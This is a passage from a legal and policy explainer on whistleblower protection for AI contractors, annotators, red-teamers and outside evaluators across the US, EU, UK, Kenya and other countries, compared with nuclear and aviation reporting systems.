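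The wider reading might not help much even if a court accepted it. The developer's most likely response to an unwelcome report is to withdraw access from the whole evaluation organisation. That does not directly change any researcher's terms of employment, and the organisation couldn't sue, because the bill protects only individuals. Gitau and colleagues are therefore right about the most important gap, but their summary understates the researcher's protection against her own organisation.

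They propose four changes to close it:

- Replace "individual" with "person", as in the False Claims Act, so that organisations can also make a claim.
- Cover a person "who has been granted access to a non-public AI system", or to related safety information, by an employer under a written agreement.
- Extend the meaning of "employer" to any entity that can influence the person's work for the developer through a written contract, whether or not it is paid.
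- Let these people go directly to a federal court if a complaint to the Labor Department isn't suitable.

This wording would cover more people than evaluators. An annotator who rates an unreleased model would probably qualify, because she usually has access to it under written terms, even if she accepted them with a click. The wider meaning of "employer" could also cover a developer that told a supplier to remove her from a project. Someone who tests a public chatbot without any agreement would still not be protected.

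The drawback is that a developer that ended a partnership because of its budget, or because the evaluators did poor work, could face a lawsuit if the evaluators had recently made a report. Some developers might respond by giving fewer outsiders access. Congress could reduce that risk by making clear that a developer may end an arrangement for reasons unconnected with a report. Precedent supports Gitau and colleagues, since Sarbanes-Oxley and the federal contractor statutes already protect people whose employer is one or more contracts away from the organisation they report on.

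### Why the bill is not yet law

The Senate referred the bill to its health, education, labour and pensions committee on the day Grassley introduced it. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026), a bill tracker last updated in June 2026, showed no further action. The bill's supporters have since tried other ways to pass it.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote because Congress treats the defence bill as one it has to pass. The original bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues write that the amendment "strengthens" the proposal by extending protection to them. The defence bill was still not final on December 1, and much of the lobbying over it concerned exports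 of AI chips, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026, also includes whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues consider it a step forward "to an extent" but are more enthusiastic about Grassley's version. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan later divided most of the draft into 11 bills and put its safety rules into a separate one, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. By December Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, so the whistleblower terms could change or disappear.

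The FRONTIER Act could also weaken state protection indirectly. The June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. According to Trahan's office, it would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If SB 53 were replaced, an engineer in California could no longer rely on a breach of its safety duties as the legal violation she needs under section 1102.5. Trahan's newer version would override only state laws that are less strict.

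In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure without a recorded vote. Any senator can block a bill under this procedure by objecting, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains. The attempt failed, and The Legal 500 reported on November 5 that the bill was still pending. Its report does not name the senator who objected.

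Senators also blocked two other AI bills at about that time, and news reports can make them hard to tell apart from the whistleblower bill. Senator Rand Paul stopped a bill by Senator John Kennedy that would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill by Senator Mark Warner, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

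Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the whistleblower protections if the defence bill doesn't include them by then. Democrats will control both chambers. Senator Bernie Sanders is expected to lead the committee that received the bill, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. That may help a proposal with Democratic sponsors, but the law firm Crowell & Moring cautions in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

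### Three people who see the same fault

Suppose a model explains how to make a nerve agent during a test before release. The developer, which is large enough to be subject to SB 53's strictest duties, then states in a published safety report that its safeguards blocked all such requests. A staff engineer, a self-employed red-teamer and an evaluation firm's employee have all seen the test result. Each tells the US Justice Department and then loses work. The table shows which of them would have a claim if they worked in the state or under the kind of contract described.

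| Law | Staff engineer | Self-employed red-teamer | Evaluation firm's employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 and SB 53 | Yes | No, unless a court decides she was really an employee | Against the firm, but not the developer |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Yes, if she told the developer first or had a good reason not to | Yes, on the same condition, if she employs nobody | Doubtful, because the false report was the developer's |
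| Sarbanes-Oxley, if the developer is a listed company | Yes, if she reasonably suspected a fraud that the Act covers | Doubtful | Against the firm, on the same condition, if it is the developer's contractor |
| Federal contractor statutes, if the testing is part of a federal contract | Yes | Doubtful | Against the firm, if it is a subcontractor |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passes it | Yes | Yes | Against the firm, but doubtful against the developer |

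The engineer has the strongest position because the developer's false claim breaks SB 53. If the developer had published nothing about the test and broken no law, she would need to be one of California's "covered employees" for protection. The red-teamer's protection depends largely on where she works. With the same contract, she could sue in New York but would probably have no claim in California unless she won the argument about her status.

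An evaluation firm's employee has some protection from retaliation by the firm, but the firm may not want to punish her. If the developer cuts off the firm's access and the firm then has no work for her, she has no clear claim against either company.

One federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), could apply to contractors, data workers and suppliers. Under this law, it is a crime to harm anyone's job or livelihood in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Gitau and colleagues note that a report to Congress would not count. Prosecutors decide whether to bring a case, and a conviction wouldn't necessarily restore the worker's income.

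A worker can lose a valid retaliation claim by filing too late. Sarbanes-Oxley allows 180 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department. A complaint to California's labour commissioner must normally be filed within a year, a New York lawsuit within two years, and a federal contractor's complaint to an inspector general within three. An annotator who is gradually given less work may not know which day the retaliation began, so she should ask a lawyer about the shortest limit that could apply.

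## Who is protected in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the countries where data work is done?

European Union law protects self-employed red-teamers, suppliers' annotators and outside evaluators if they report a breach of EU law in certain fields. UK law protects reports on more subjects, including dangers that break no law, but leaves out many freelancers. Kenya, the Philippines and India have no general whistleblower law that covers a private supplier's data workers, though Kenyan courts have let workers bring claims against a foreign developer.

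### Whom the EU Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum rules that every member state has to write into its own law. It applies to people who learned of a breach through their work, including at least:

- employees and civil servants;
- self-employed people;
- shareholders, managers, volunteers and trainees;
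- anyone working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers.

Former workers and job applicants are also protected. The breach can be in any organisation the person deals with through work, so a researcher whose institute tests a model under an unpaid partnership could be protected if she reported the developer. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the United States would not give her a clear claim against the developer.

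The Directive also protects people who help make the report, relatives and colleagues who could face retaliation over it, and "legal entities" that the reporting person owns or works for. Its list of retaliation includes cancelling a contract for goods or services, failing to renew a temporary employment contract, industry-wide blacklisting and loss of income. If a developer dropped a supplier because one of the supplier's annotators had gone to an authority, the supplier could have its own claim. Cutting off a platform worker's tasks could also count as retaliation.

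A supplier that reports a client in its own name is less protected, because only a natural person can be a "reporting person". It would be better protected if one of its managers made the report.

The main limit is that a report must concern EU law in a listed field, such as product safety, consumer protection, public health, privacy or network security. Acts that defeat the purpose of a rule count even if they are not strictly unlawful. A report of intimate footage in a training set would probably qualify under privacy law. But the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, noted during the final negotiations in 2019 that worker protection was not included. A moderator who reported unpaid hours or a lack of psychological support would need a national law that goes further than the Directive. In the *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*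 by the EESC, an EU advisory committee, many of the people consulted considered the Directive's scope too narrow on workplace issues.

### Deadlines, authorities and the press

Private companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. They have to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Some companies, mainly in finance, need a channel whatever their size.

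A company must open its internal reporting channel to its own workers, but it can choose whether to open it to freelancers and suppliers' staff. France also requires companies to include the staff of contractors and subcontractors, but in a country that applies only the EU minimum, a developer could lawfully refuse reports from a supplier's annotators. It is doubtful that an annotator's email to the developer's safety team would count as a protected internal report there. The supplier must have its own channel if it has at least 50 workers, but an annotator may have to use that channel to report her own team lead.

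She doesn't have to use either company's channel first. Member states must encourage internal reporting where it is safe and effective, but anyone can go straight to a public authority. The authority also has seven days to acknowledge the report and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. If the matter is outside its powers, it must pass the report to the right authority and tell her. So an annotator who doesn't know whether mislabelled data is a matter for a product safety or a data protection authority won't lose her protection if she picks the wrong one.

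Each member state decides whether authorities and companies must accept anonymous reports. Someone who reports anonymously and is identified later still qualifies for protection.

The rules for going public are stricter. A person is protected if she has already reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time. She can also go public straight away if she reasonably believes that:

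- there may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage; or
- reporting to an authority would carry a risk of retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy evidence.

The Nairobi annotators who told Swedish newspapers about Meta's smart glasses would have had trouble meeting these conditions if they had worked in the EU. They feared their employer, but they would also have had to explain why a confidential report to a data protection authority was too risky or pointless. A member state's own rules on press sources might still have helped them.

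If a person proves in court that she made a report and then suffered a detriment, the court presumes that the detriment was retaliation, and whoever imposed it must show that it had "duly justified grounds". This would have changed the argument over Ricardo Levario, the GlobalLogic rater who lost his job hours after human resources answered his complaint, although he complained mainly about pay and conditions. The presumption applies to a detriment suffered by the reporting person, so a supplier that sues over a cancelled contract may not benefit from it.

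### How the AI Act brings in reports about AI

Article 87 of the AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, applies the Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Parliament and the member states amended the Act that summer but left Article 87 unchanged, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke.

The amendments did change what there is to report:

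| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Most bans on specific AI practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 87 | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as education and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

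If an annotator finds in 2026 that a developer tests an exam-grading system carelessly, she may have no breach of the Act to report until December 2027. She could still rely on another listed field, such as privacy.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. This matters to red-teamers, who usually work on unreleased models. But the Directive covers potential breaches that are "very likely to occur" as well as those that have happened. A red-teamer who learns that a developer is about to release a model without the safeguards the Act requires has a good argument that she is reporting a likely breach. The argument is weaker a year before release, when the developer could still fix the problem. No court appears to have decided how long before release a worker can report and still be protected.

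The annotator whose team lead told her to mark borderline answers about toxic chemicals as harmless could reasonably suspect a breach of the developer's duty to reduce serious risks if she worked in Dublin and the model was among the most capable. She would need only reasonable grounds, even if she turned out to be wrong. She could use the reporting tool of the Commission's AI Office, because only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models and the Directive protects people who report to EU bodies.

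#### National laws may lag behind

A worker who sues a private company normally has to rely on the national law that implements the Directive. All 27 member states now have such a law, but none fully complies with the Directive, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). The European Commission has not yet taken action against any member state over the content of its law, only over late adoption.

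National laws can also leave out the AI Act. Some EU laws were added to the Directive's annex of covered laws, but the AI Act instead applies the Directive through its own Article 87. A member state that copied the annex into its statute might therefore have a list without the AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the Act, warns of a possible lag in some countries. Courts should interpret national law to fit EU law as far as they can, but a worker might have to go to court to rely on this. Before she reports, she can ask a lawyer or the authority whether the national list includes the AI Act.

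The Directive may change. The Commission is evaluating it, and its public questionnaire closed in April 2026. NEIWA (2026), a network of European whistleblowing authorities, called the Directive's impact uneven and recommended targeted amendments. Nowers and Terracol (2026) warn in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* that reopening the text could allow governments to weaken it.

### Would the Directive protect an annotator in Nairobi?

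The legal texts partly answer this question. The AI Act applies to a developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, even if the developer is based in the United States, so an annotator in Nairobi could know about a breach of EU law. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to a national market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale. No article of the Directive limits protection by nationality or place of work.

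Courts have not yet decided whether the national laws that implement the Directive protect someone who works outside the EU. The answer probably depends on who employs that person.

**An EU supplier employs her directly.** EU rules generally let an employee sue her employer in the member state where it is based. It is less clear which law the court would apply, since employment contracts usually follow the law of the country where the person works. She could argue that a ban on retaliation binds a company in the EU wherever its staff work, and that a supplier could otherwise avoid the ban by moving the work abroad. The supplier would reply that the Directive defines employees and self-employed people through treaty articles on free movement within the EU. But the category that fits her best, people working under the supervision of suppliers, does not refer to those articles. Her argument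 is serious, though there is no precedent for it.

**A Kenyan company employs her, and the customer is a US developer that sells in the EU.** She could still report a breach of the AI Act, but she would probably have no protection. Her employer, her work and any dismissal would all be in Kenya, and a Kenyan court would not normally apply an EU country's whistleblower law. She might be protected if the developer's European subsidiary ended the supplier's contract because of her report. This is plausible, since Meta's Irish company is a defendant in the Kenyan moderators' cases, but it is untested.

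She would still benefit from reporting to an EU authority, because it must keep her identity confidential. Confidentiality may be worth more than a right to compensation to someone who can't sue.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain's rules are in the Employment Rights Act 1996, and Northern Ireland has similar ones. The Act protects "workers", a wider group than employees. This group includes people who contract to do work personally, unless the other party is really a client or customer of the person's own business.

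For whistleblowing, the Act extends the meaning of "worker" further, in two ways that matter to outside workers:

- It covers people whom a third party introduces or supplies, if the supplier or the client substantially sets the terms of their work. Whoever substantially sets those terms counts as an employer. In *Day v Health Education England* (2017), the Court of Appeal accepted that both organisations could do so at once.
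- It covers people who work somewhere the hirer doesn't control, such as their own homes, even if their contract lets them send a substitute.

A red-teamer placed by an agency in a developer's London office could have a claim against both the agency and the developer. A supplier's employee has a clear claim against the supplier, but to bring one against the developer, she would have to show that the developer substantially set the terms of her work. The developer's control of her task times and software would help show this, but might not be enough if the supplier decided her pay and hours.

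The extension for home workers could help annotators on task platforms, whose contracts sometimes allow substitutes. They would still have to show that they were not running a business with the platform as its customer.

#### Who remains outside

The definition of "worker" in British whistleblowing law will often exclude a consultant who tests models for several clients through her own business, an unpaid evaluator who has no work contract, and a supplier that reports as a company. In 2025 the Court of Appeal held in *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* that external job applicants are not covered either, though the EU's Whistleblower Directive does protect them. People who work entirely abroad usually have no claim unless their job has an unusually strong connection with Great Britain. A London supplier's annotators in Nairobi would rarely meet that test.

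#### What a worker can report, and to whom

A worker must reasonably believe that her report is in the public interest and tends to show wrongdoing of certain kinds, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not it is illegal. In Manchester, the annotator with the toxic chemical answers would therefore not need to find a breach of an AI law.

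A worker who reasonably believes that a company other than her employer is mainly at fault can report to that company on the same terms as to her employer. An annotator in Manchester who works for a supplier can therefore use a developer's hotline and still be protected if the supplier punishes her. It is unclear whether the American bill would protect such a report.

A worker can also report to a regulator on the government's list if the matter is within its remit and she reasonably believes her information is substantially true. The conditions for telling a journalist are much stricter, as in the EU. If she complains that an employer mistreated her, the employer has to show why it acted as it did.

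Reform so far has not changed who is covered. The Employment Rights Act 2025 made clear that, from April 2026, a report of sexual harassment can be a protected disclosure. It also provides for extending the time limit for tribunal claims from three months to six, but the start date depends on further regulations. Until a lawyer confirms that the longer limit applies, it is safer to work to three months. The government has promised to consult on simpler categories of employment status, which could bring in more freelancers. Private members' bills for an independent Office of the Whistleblower have failed in several earlier sessions of Parliament.

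### What protects a whistleblower in Kenya?

Kenya had no general whistleblower law by the end of 2025, although its politicians had debated bills for years. The Bribery Act 2016 makes it an offence to harass or dismiss someone for reporting bribery, and Kenya's main anti-corruption law also protects informers. Neither law would normally cover a warning about an AI model.

The Employment Act 2007 is more useful to a supplier's staff because it bars an employer from dismissing an employee for making a complaint against the employer, unless the complaint was irresponsible and without foundation. This would help an annotator who complained to the labour ministry about her supplier, but is less likely to help her if she complained about the developer. The Act does not cover self-employed people on task platforms.

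#### Suing a foreign developer

Former moderators in Kenya have brought cases under employment law and the country's constitution, which gives everyone a right to fair labour practices. These cases have produced the clearest rulings so far on whether a foreign developer can be sued in the country where its data work is done.

*Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), the Court of Appeal judgment published by Kenya Law, sets out the arguments. Meta's lawyer said that its companies were registered in the United States and Ireland, had no real or virtual presence in Kenya, and could not breach a constitution that applies only within Kenya. She also said that Sama accepted full responsibility as Daniel Motaung's employer. Motaung's lawyer replied that Facebook had millions of Kenyan users, that Meta earned money from them and paid Kenya's digital service tax, and that the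 alleged violations had happened in Nairobi.

The lower courts ruled against Meta on different grounds. Nothias (2026), in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, writes that Meta's commercial operations in the country helped to persuade the judge in Motaung's case. In the passages that the Court of Appeal quoted, the judge gave a narrower reason. The judge found that Motaung had not followed the rules for serving papers on a foreign company, but thought it fairer to let him correct this than to remove Meta from the case. In January 2024, Motaung received permission to serve the papers abroad.

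In the case of the dismissed moderators, another judge held in April 2023 that the dispute concerned employment in Kenya, and that it made no difference whether the alleged violations took place in a physical or a virtual space. That reasoning would also fit annotators, who deal with a developer mostly through its software.

The Court of Appeal let both cases go ahead in September 2024. In a separate decision, it set aside a judge's orders on the moderators' working conditions because he had issued final orders at a preliminary stage, according to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*. Nothias reports that the labour court also called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used its software. No full trial has been completed, so that point isn't settled for other workers.

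Progress has been slow. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* report from April 2026, the court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination about her written evidence. This step is procedural, though the headline suggests that the moderators had won.

Kenya's High Court reached a similar result in a different kind of case. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan human rights group allege that Facebook's algorithms spread hatred during the war in Tigray. The court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the claim because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the plaintiffs filed it (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). Sama ran that centre, so outsourcing the work did not keep Meta out of the Kenyan courts.

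But the ruling may not protect workers who sue after a developer has left the country. Meta said that Sama's moderation work stopped in March 2023, three months after the claim. If a developer had already left, it might argue that a later claim had no such connection. Workers would therefore have a reason to sue soon after a project ends, when they can least afford it.

#### Two bills that pull in different directions

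Kenya's Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024, whose changes parliament approved in August 2026, would make outsourcing companies responsible for workers' claims. The country's gig workers' union fears that this would shield those companies' clients. The bill's sponsor, Senator Aaron Cheruiyot, replied in The Standard's *Fury erupts over Bill silencing tech workers' rights* that Kenyan labour law would still apply to employment disputes.

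Making the supplier responsible doesn't by itself release the developer from liability, so the courts might still allow claims against both. If they read the bill as releasing the developer, a worker whose supplier is winding up, as Sama is, could win in court but collect nothing.

Thirty-six digital workers asked the High Court to stop the bill, but in June 2026 a judge dismissed their petition as premature because parliament had not yet passed the bill, according to *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026). The judge did not decide whether the law would be constitutional, so the workers could try again if the president signs it.

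The Star (2025) reported that a separate Business Laws (Amendment) Bill from 2025 would let unregistered foreign companies sue and be sued in Kenyan courts. That would remove one of Meta's main arguments. If both bills became law, a Kenyan worker could find it easier to sue a foreign developer but harder to hold it liable.

### The Philippines, India, Ghana and South Africa

The **Philippines** has a witness protection programme but no general whistleblower law. Its 2018 workplace safety law forbids employers, including contractors and subcontractors, from punishing workers who give information to labour inspectors. A content moderator could rely on this law if she told an inspector about trauma at work, but probably not if she reported a dangerous model. The Labor Code already makes a client liable alongside its contractor for unpaid wages.

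**India** passed a Whistle Blowers Protection Act in 2014, but the government had not brought it into force by 2025. It would not help most data workers anyway, because it concerns wrongdoing by public officials. Company law requires listed companies, and some others with large loans or public deposits, to set up a reporting channel with safeguards for directors and employees. An unlisted supplier may have no such duty, and a listed one doesn't have to open its channel to freelancers.

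**Ghana**, where outsourcing companies have also moderated content for Meta, has a wider law. Its Whistleblower Act of 2006 lets people report a person or an institution they don't work for. Reports can cover breaches of the law and dangers to the health or safety of an individual or a community. The Act bans victimisation by the employer, fellow employees or anyone else, so under its wording a client could be responsible too. People can report to their employer, the police, the attorney general, members of parliament and several others, but none of these has particular knowledge of AI.

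**South Africa** amended its Protected Disclosures Act in 2017 to cover independent contractors, consultants and agency workers. If an employer punishes a worker for reporting wrongdoing, and does so with a client's authority or knowledge, the employer and the client can both be liable. This is close to the protection an annotator would need when a developer asks a supplier to take her off a project, though she would have to prove what the developer knew. Other countries where data work is done could copy the rule without passing a law on AI.

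On paper, these laws protect annotators in Accra or Johannesburg better than annotators in Nairobi, Manila or Hyderabad are protected. There is no sign yet that a data worker has used either law against an AI developer.

### The six positions in the EU, the UK and Kenya

The table assumes that each person works in the place named and reports a serious fault in a model to a public authority. In the EU, the fault must also be a suspected breach of a law that the Directive covers.

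| Position | European Union | United Kingdom | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed contractor hired directly | Yes | Only if the developer isn't a client of her own business | No general protection |
| Agency worker | Yes, against the agency and, on the Directive's wording, the developer | Yes, against whichever of them substantially sets her terms | Limited protection from dismissal by the agency |
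| Supplier's employee | Yes, against the supplier and, on the Directive's wording, the developer | Yes against the supplier, but doubtful against the developer | Limited protection from dismissal by the supplier, and an untested claim against the developer |
| Worker of a subcontractor or online task platform | Yes, even if self-employed | Often, but disputes over status are likely | Limited if an employee, none if self-employed |
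| Outside evaluator | Yes, including under an unpaid partnership | An evaluation firm's employee against the firm, but not usually against the developer | Limited protection from dismissal by her own organisation |
| The supplier itself | Only if it is connected with a person who reported | No | No |

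## How do nuclear, aviation and financial regulators handle contractors' reports?

In the US nuclear and aviation industries, a supplier's employee who sees a danger can report it to a sector regulator, an authority that sets and enforces rules for one industry. The regulator already has rules on the subject, and it can inspect companies and penalise those that break them. Her employer may not lawfully punish her for reporting the danger. In finance, the SEC also pays for useful information, even from people who never worked for the company. But workers in these industries still report retaliation, and most of their complaints end without a finding in their favour.

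### Nuclear power

Suppose a welder who works for a subcontractor at a nuclear plant sees her supervisor sign inspection records for welds that nobody has inspected. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects her if she reports him. The law's text, which the Labor Department's workplace safety agency (OSHA) publishes on its website as *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, defines employers to include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), companies that hold or have applied for an NRC licence, and those companies' contractors and subcontractors. If the welder's employer dismisses her for reporting him, she has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department.

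The NRC's *Employee protection* rule, 10 CFR 50.7, bars licence holders, applicants and their contractors and subcontractors from retaliating. The Labor Department can order the subcontractor to give the welder back her job and lost pay, and the NRC can fine it even if she never brings a claim. Both sets of rules protect employees, so a self-employed consultant might first have to argue that she counts as one, as she would in California.

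Nuclear suppliers also have to report their own faults. The U.S. Code's *Compliance with safety regulations* section requires directors and responsible officers of firms that build, own, operate or supply components for a nuclear facility to notify the NRC if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. OpenAI's supplier code also forbids suppliers to hide safety-relevant defects, but a data supplier can comply by telling OpenAI, without notifying a regulator.

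#### From report to closure

The welder would normally tell her supervisor, but he is the person she suspects. She could use the plant operator's employee concerns programme, an internal channel outside the usual chain of command. She could also go straight to the NRC, which has inspectors based at the plants. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 explains much of what would happen next:

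1. The NRC records her report as an allegation, meaning a claim of "impropriety or inadequacy" in an activity it regulates that nobody has yet shown to be true. One allegation typically contains one to three separate concerns.
2. Staff decide how to check each concern. They can send inspectors, or put the concern to the operator and ask for a response. If someone may have broken the rules deliberately, as the supervisor seems to have done, the NRC's Office of Investigations can take over.
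3. The NRC decides whether the evidence substantiates each concern and, if it does, whether to act against the company.
4. It closes the case and tells the welder the outcome, provided it knows who she is.

A contractor who reports to the wrong nuclear authority does not have to start again. In 39 states, the state government licenses some uses of radioactive material, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) forwards concerns about companies with state licenses to that government. The NRC leaves out the contractor's identity if she wants to stay anonymous.

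The NRC has a separate procedure for claims of retaliation. The welder would have to give facts suggesting that she raised a safety matter, that her employer acted against her, and that the people responsible knew she had raised it and acted at least partly for that reason. The NRC can then offer both sides mediation before it investigates. A settlement may get her money sooner, but it ends the NRC's inquiry before the regulator establishes whether the company retaliated.

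#### How many reports, and how many come from contractors?

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, compared with 268 in 2023. It substantiated 18 per cent of reactor cases in 2024. Over five years, it substantiated about 22 per cent of reactor concerns and 47 per cent of concerns about companies that handle nuclear material outside reactors, such as fuel plant operators. An unsubstantiated concern may still be true. An anonymous person at Quad Cities, a plant in Illinois, reported that staff were discouraged from speaking up, but gave too little detail for the NRC to check.

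The NRC examined two plants with unusually many reports from people on site. Contractors' employees made 21 per cent of these reports at Saint Lucie in Florida (four or five reports) and 18 per cent at Quad Cities (two reports). These numbers are too small to show much about the industry. Most of the contractors' reports at Saint Lucie came during outages, when a plant shuts down for refuelling and repairs and brings in temporary crews.

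The highest yearly count at any reactor site between 2020 and 2024 was 38, at Vogtle in Georgia in 2021, while contractors were building two new reactors there. By 2024 the count for those reactors had fallen to four. The site totals don't separate contractors from the operator's own staff, but the pattern suggests that people working on large, temporary projects do use the reporting system.

The NRC publishes no complaint figures for individual contractors, partly because an employer with a small workforce could use them to work out who had reported. Publishing such figures for AI data suppliers would create the same risk for a team of ten annotators.

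#### Fear of reporting at Saint Lucie

Reports from people on site at Saint Lucie rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024. An NRC team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had created what the NRC calls a chilled work environment. Most operators would not raise nuclear safety concerns with their managers. Inspectors also interviewed 12 people in other departments. These people felt free to raise concerns, but most hesitated to use the internal employee concerns programme.

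The NRC checked the plant again in December 2024 and March 2025, and the March inspection found no new problems of this kind. Later NRC figures show that reports from everyone outside the agency fell from 21 in 2024 to 3 in 2025. Managers may have improved, or people may have given up on reporting. Either would lower the count, so the interviews are more useful evidence.

By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation claims from 2024, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Only 41 per cent of the claims at reactors had met the initial test. The NRC had closed about a quarter of those that did, and in 83 per cent of the closed cases the worker had withdrawn the complaint before the NRC reached a conclusion. Some may have settled, found other work or lost patience. A welder who wants her job back would probably do better to focus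 on her claim at the Labor Department, which can order her employer to reinstate her.

### Aviation

A US law from 2000, known as AIR21, protects people who report breaches of air safety rules. It originally covered employees of airlines and their contractors. Congress rewrote it in December 2020, according to the U.S. Code, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. The current text, in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, also bars aircraft manufacturers and their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers from retaliating. A parts inspector at a Boeing supplier therefore gained this protection about 20 years after an airline mechanic.

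A worker can have this protection and still fail to get the fault corrected. Joshua Dean was a quality auditor at Spirit AeroSystems, which built fuselages for Boeing. By his account, he warned managers in October 2022 about wrongly drilled holes in a part of the 737 MAX that helps to keep the cabin pressurised. Spirit dismissed him in April 2023, though the timing does not prove that it did so because of the warning. The two companies disclosed the drilling fault that August, about ten months after the warning he described.

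Complaints to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), often end early too. The Seattle Times examined 728 whistleblower complaints from 2020 to 2023. According to Flying, about 8.5 per cent led the FAA to find a violation, and the FAA dismissed nearly 40 per cent before the fact-finding stage. It often did so because a complaint contained too little information or repeated an existing allegation. But when several people report the same fault, it may be widespread. The FAA disputed parts of the newspaper's account and said it investigated more complaints than the article claimed.

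The FAA's 8.5 per cent and the NRC's 22 per cent are not directly comparable because they measure different things, and a concern can be accurate without showing that anyone broke a rule.

#### A separate system for mistakes and near misses

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to a crash on December 1, 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain and everyone on board died. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

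The FAA helps fund the system, but NASA, the US space agency, has run it since 1976. The FAA feared that its power to punish people would discourage them from reporting, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from AOPA, a US pilots' association.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) allows pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and "any other person" to report an actual or potential safety problem. Their employer doesn't matter, so a contractor's mechanic can use the same form as an airline's own.

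NASA removes the person's identity in several steps, most of which appear in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

1. The form has a detachable strip for the person's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may phone the person to clarify something.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the person as proof of the report. It normally keeps no copy.
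4. Analysts delete other details that could identify the person or anyone else in the report.
5. NASA destroys the original.

Reports of crimes and accidents are exceptions, and NASA passes them on with the names included. Crime reports go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accident reports go to the FAA and the federal accident investigators.

The FAA may not otherwise use these reports to punish anyone. It also waives fines and licence suspensions for a person who broke a rule, even if it learned of the breach from another source, on four conditions:

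- The breach was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person to have broken its rules in the previous five years.
- The person reported to NASA within 10 days of the breach, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still record that the person broke the rule.

Whistleblower laws rarely help people who are partly at fault for the problem they report. An annotator who approved medical answers without reading them because the timer was about to run out would have to admit to careless work to explain the problem. An immunity like the FAA's could encourage her to speak, but the FAA can offer immunity because it is the body that would impose the fine. The annotator would worry more about her supplier, which would have to agree not to punish her.

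#### What happens to 100,000 reports a year?

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023. By 2025 it was receiving an average of about 11,000 a month, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet. Pilots send most of them. Mechanics sent 260 of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026, about 3 per cent, and NASA does not show how many of those mechanics worked for contractors.

Few reports lead to a direct warning. NASA sent 36 alerts that month to organisations that could correct a hazard. After an earlier alert, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots might misread in bad weather. NASA cannot order such changes, and it does not study every report in depth. An older InvestigateWest article said only 20 per cent of reports were fully processed, at a time when the system's funding had not risen since 1997.

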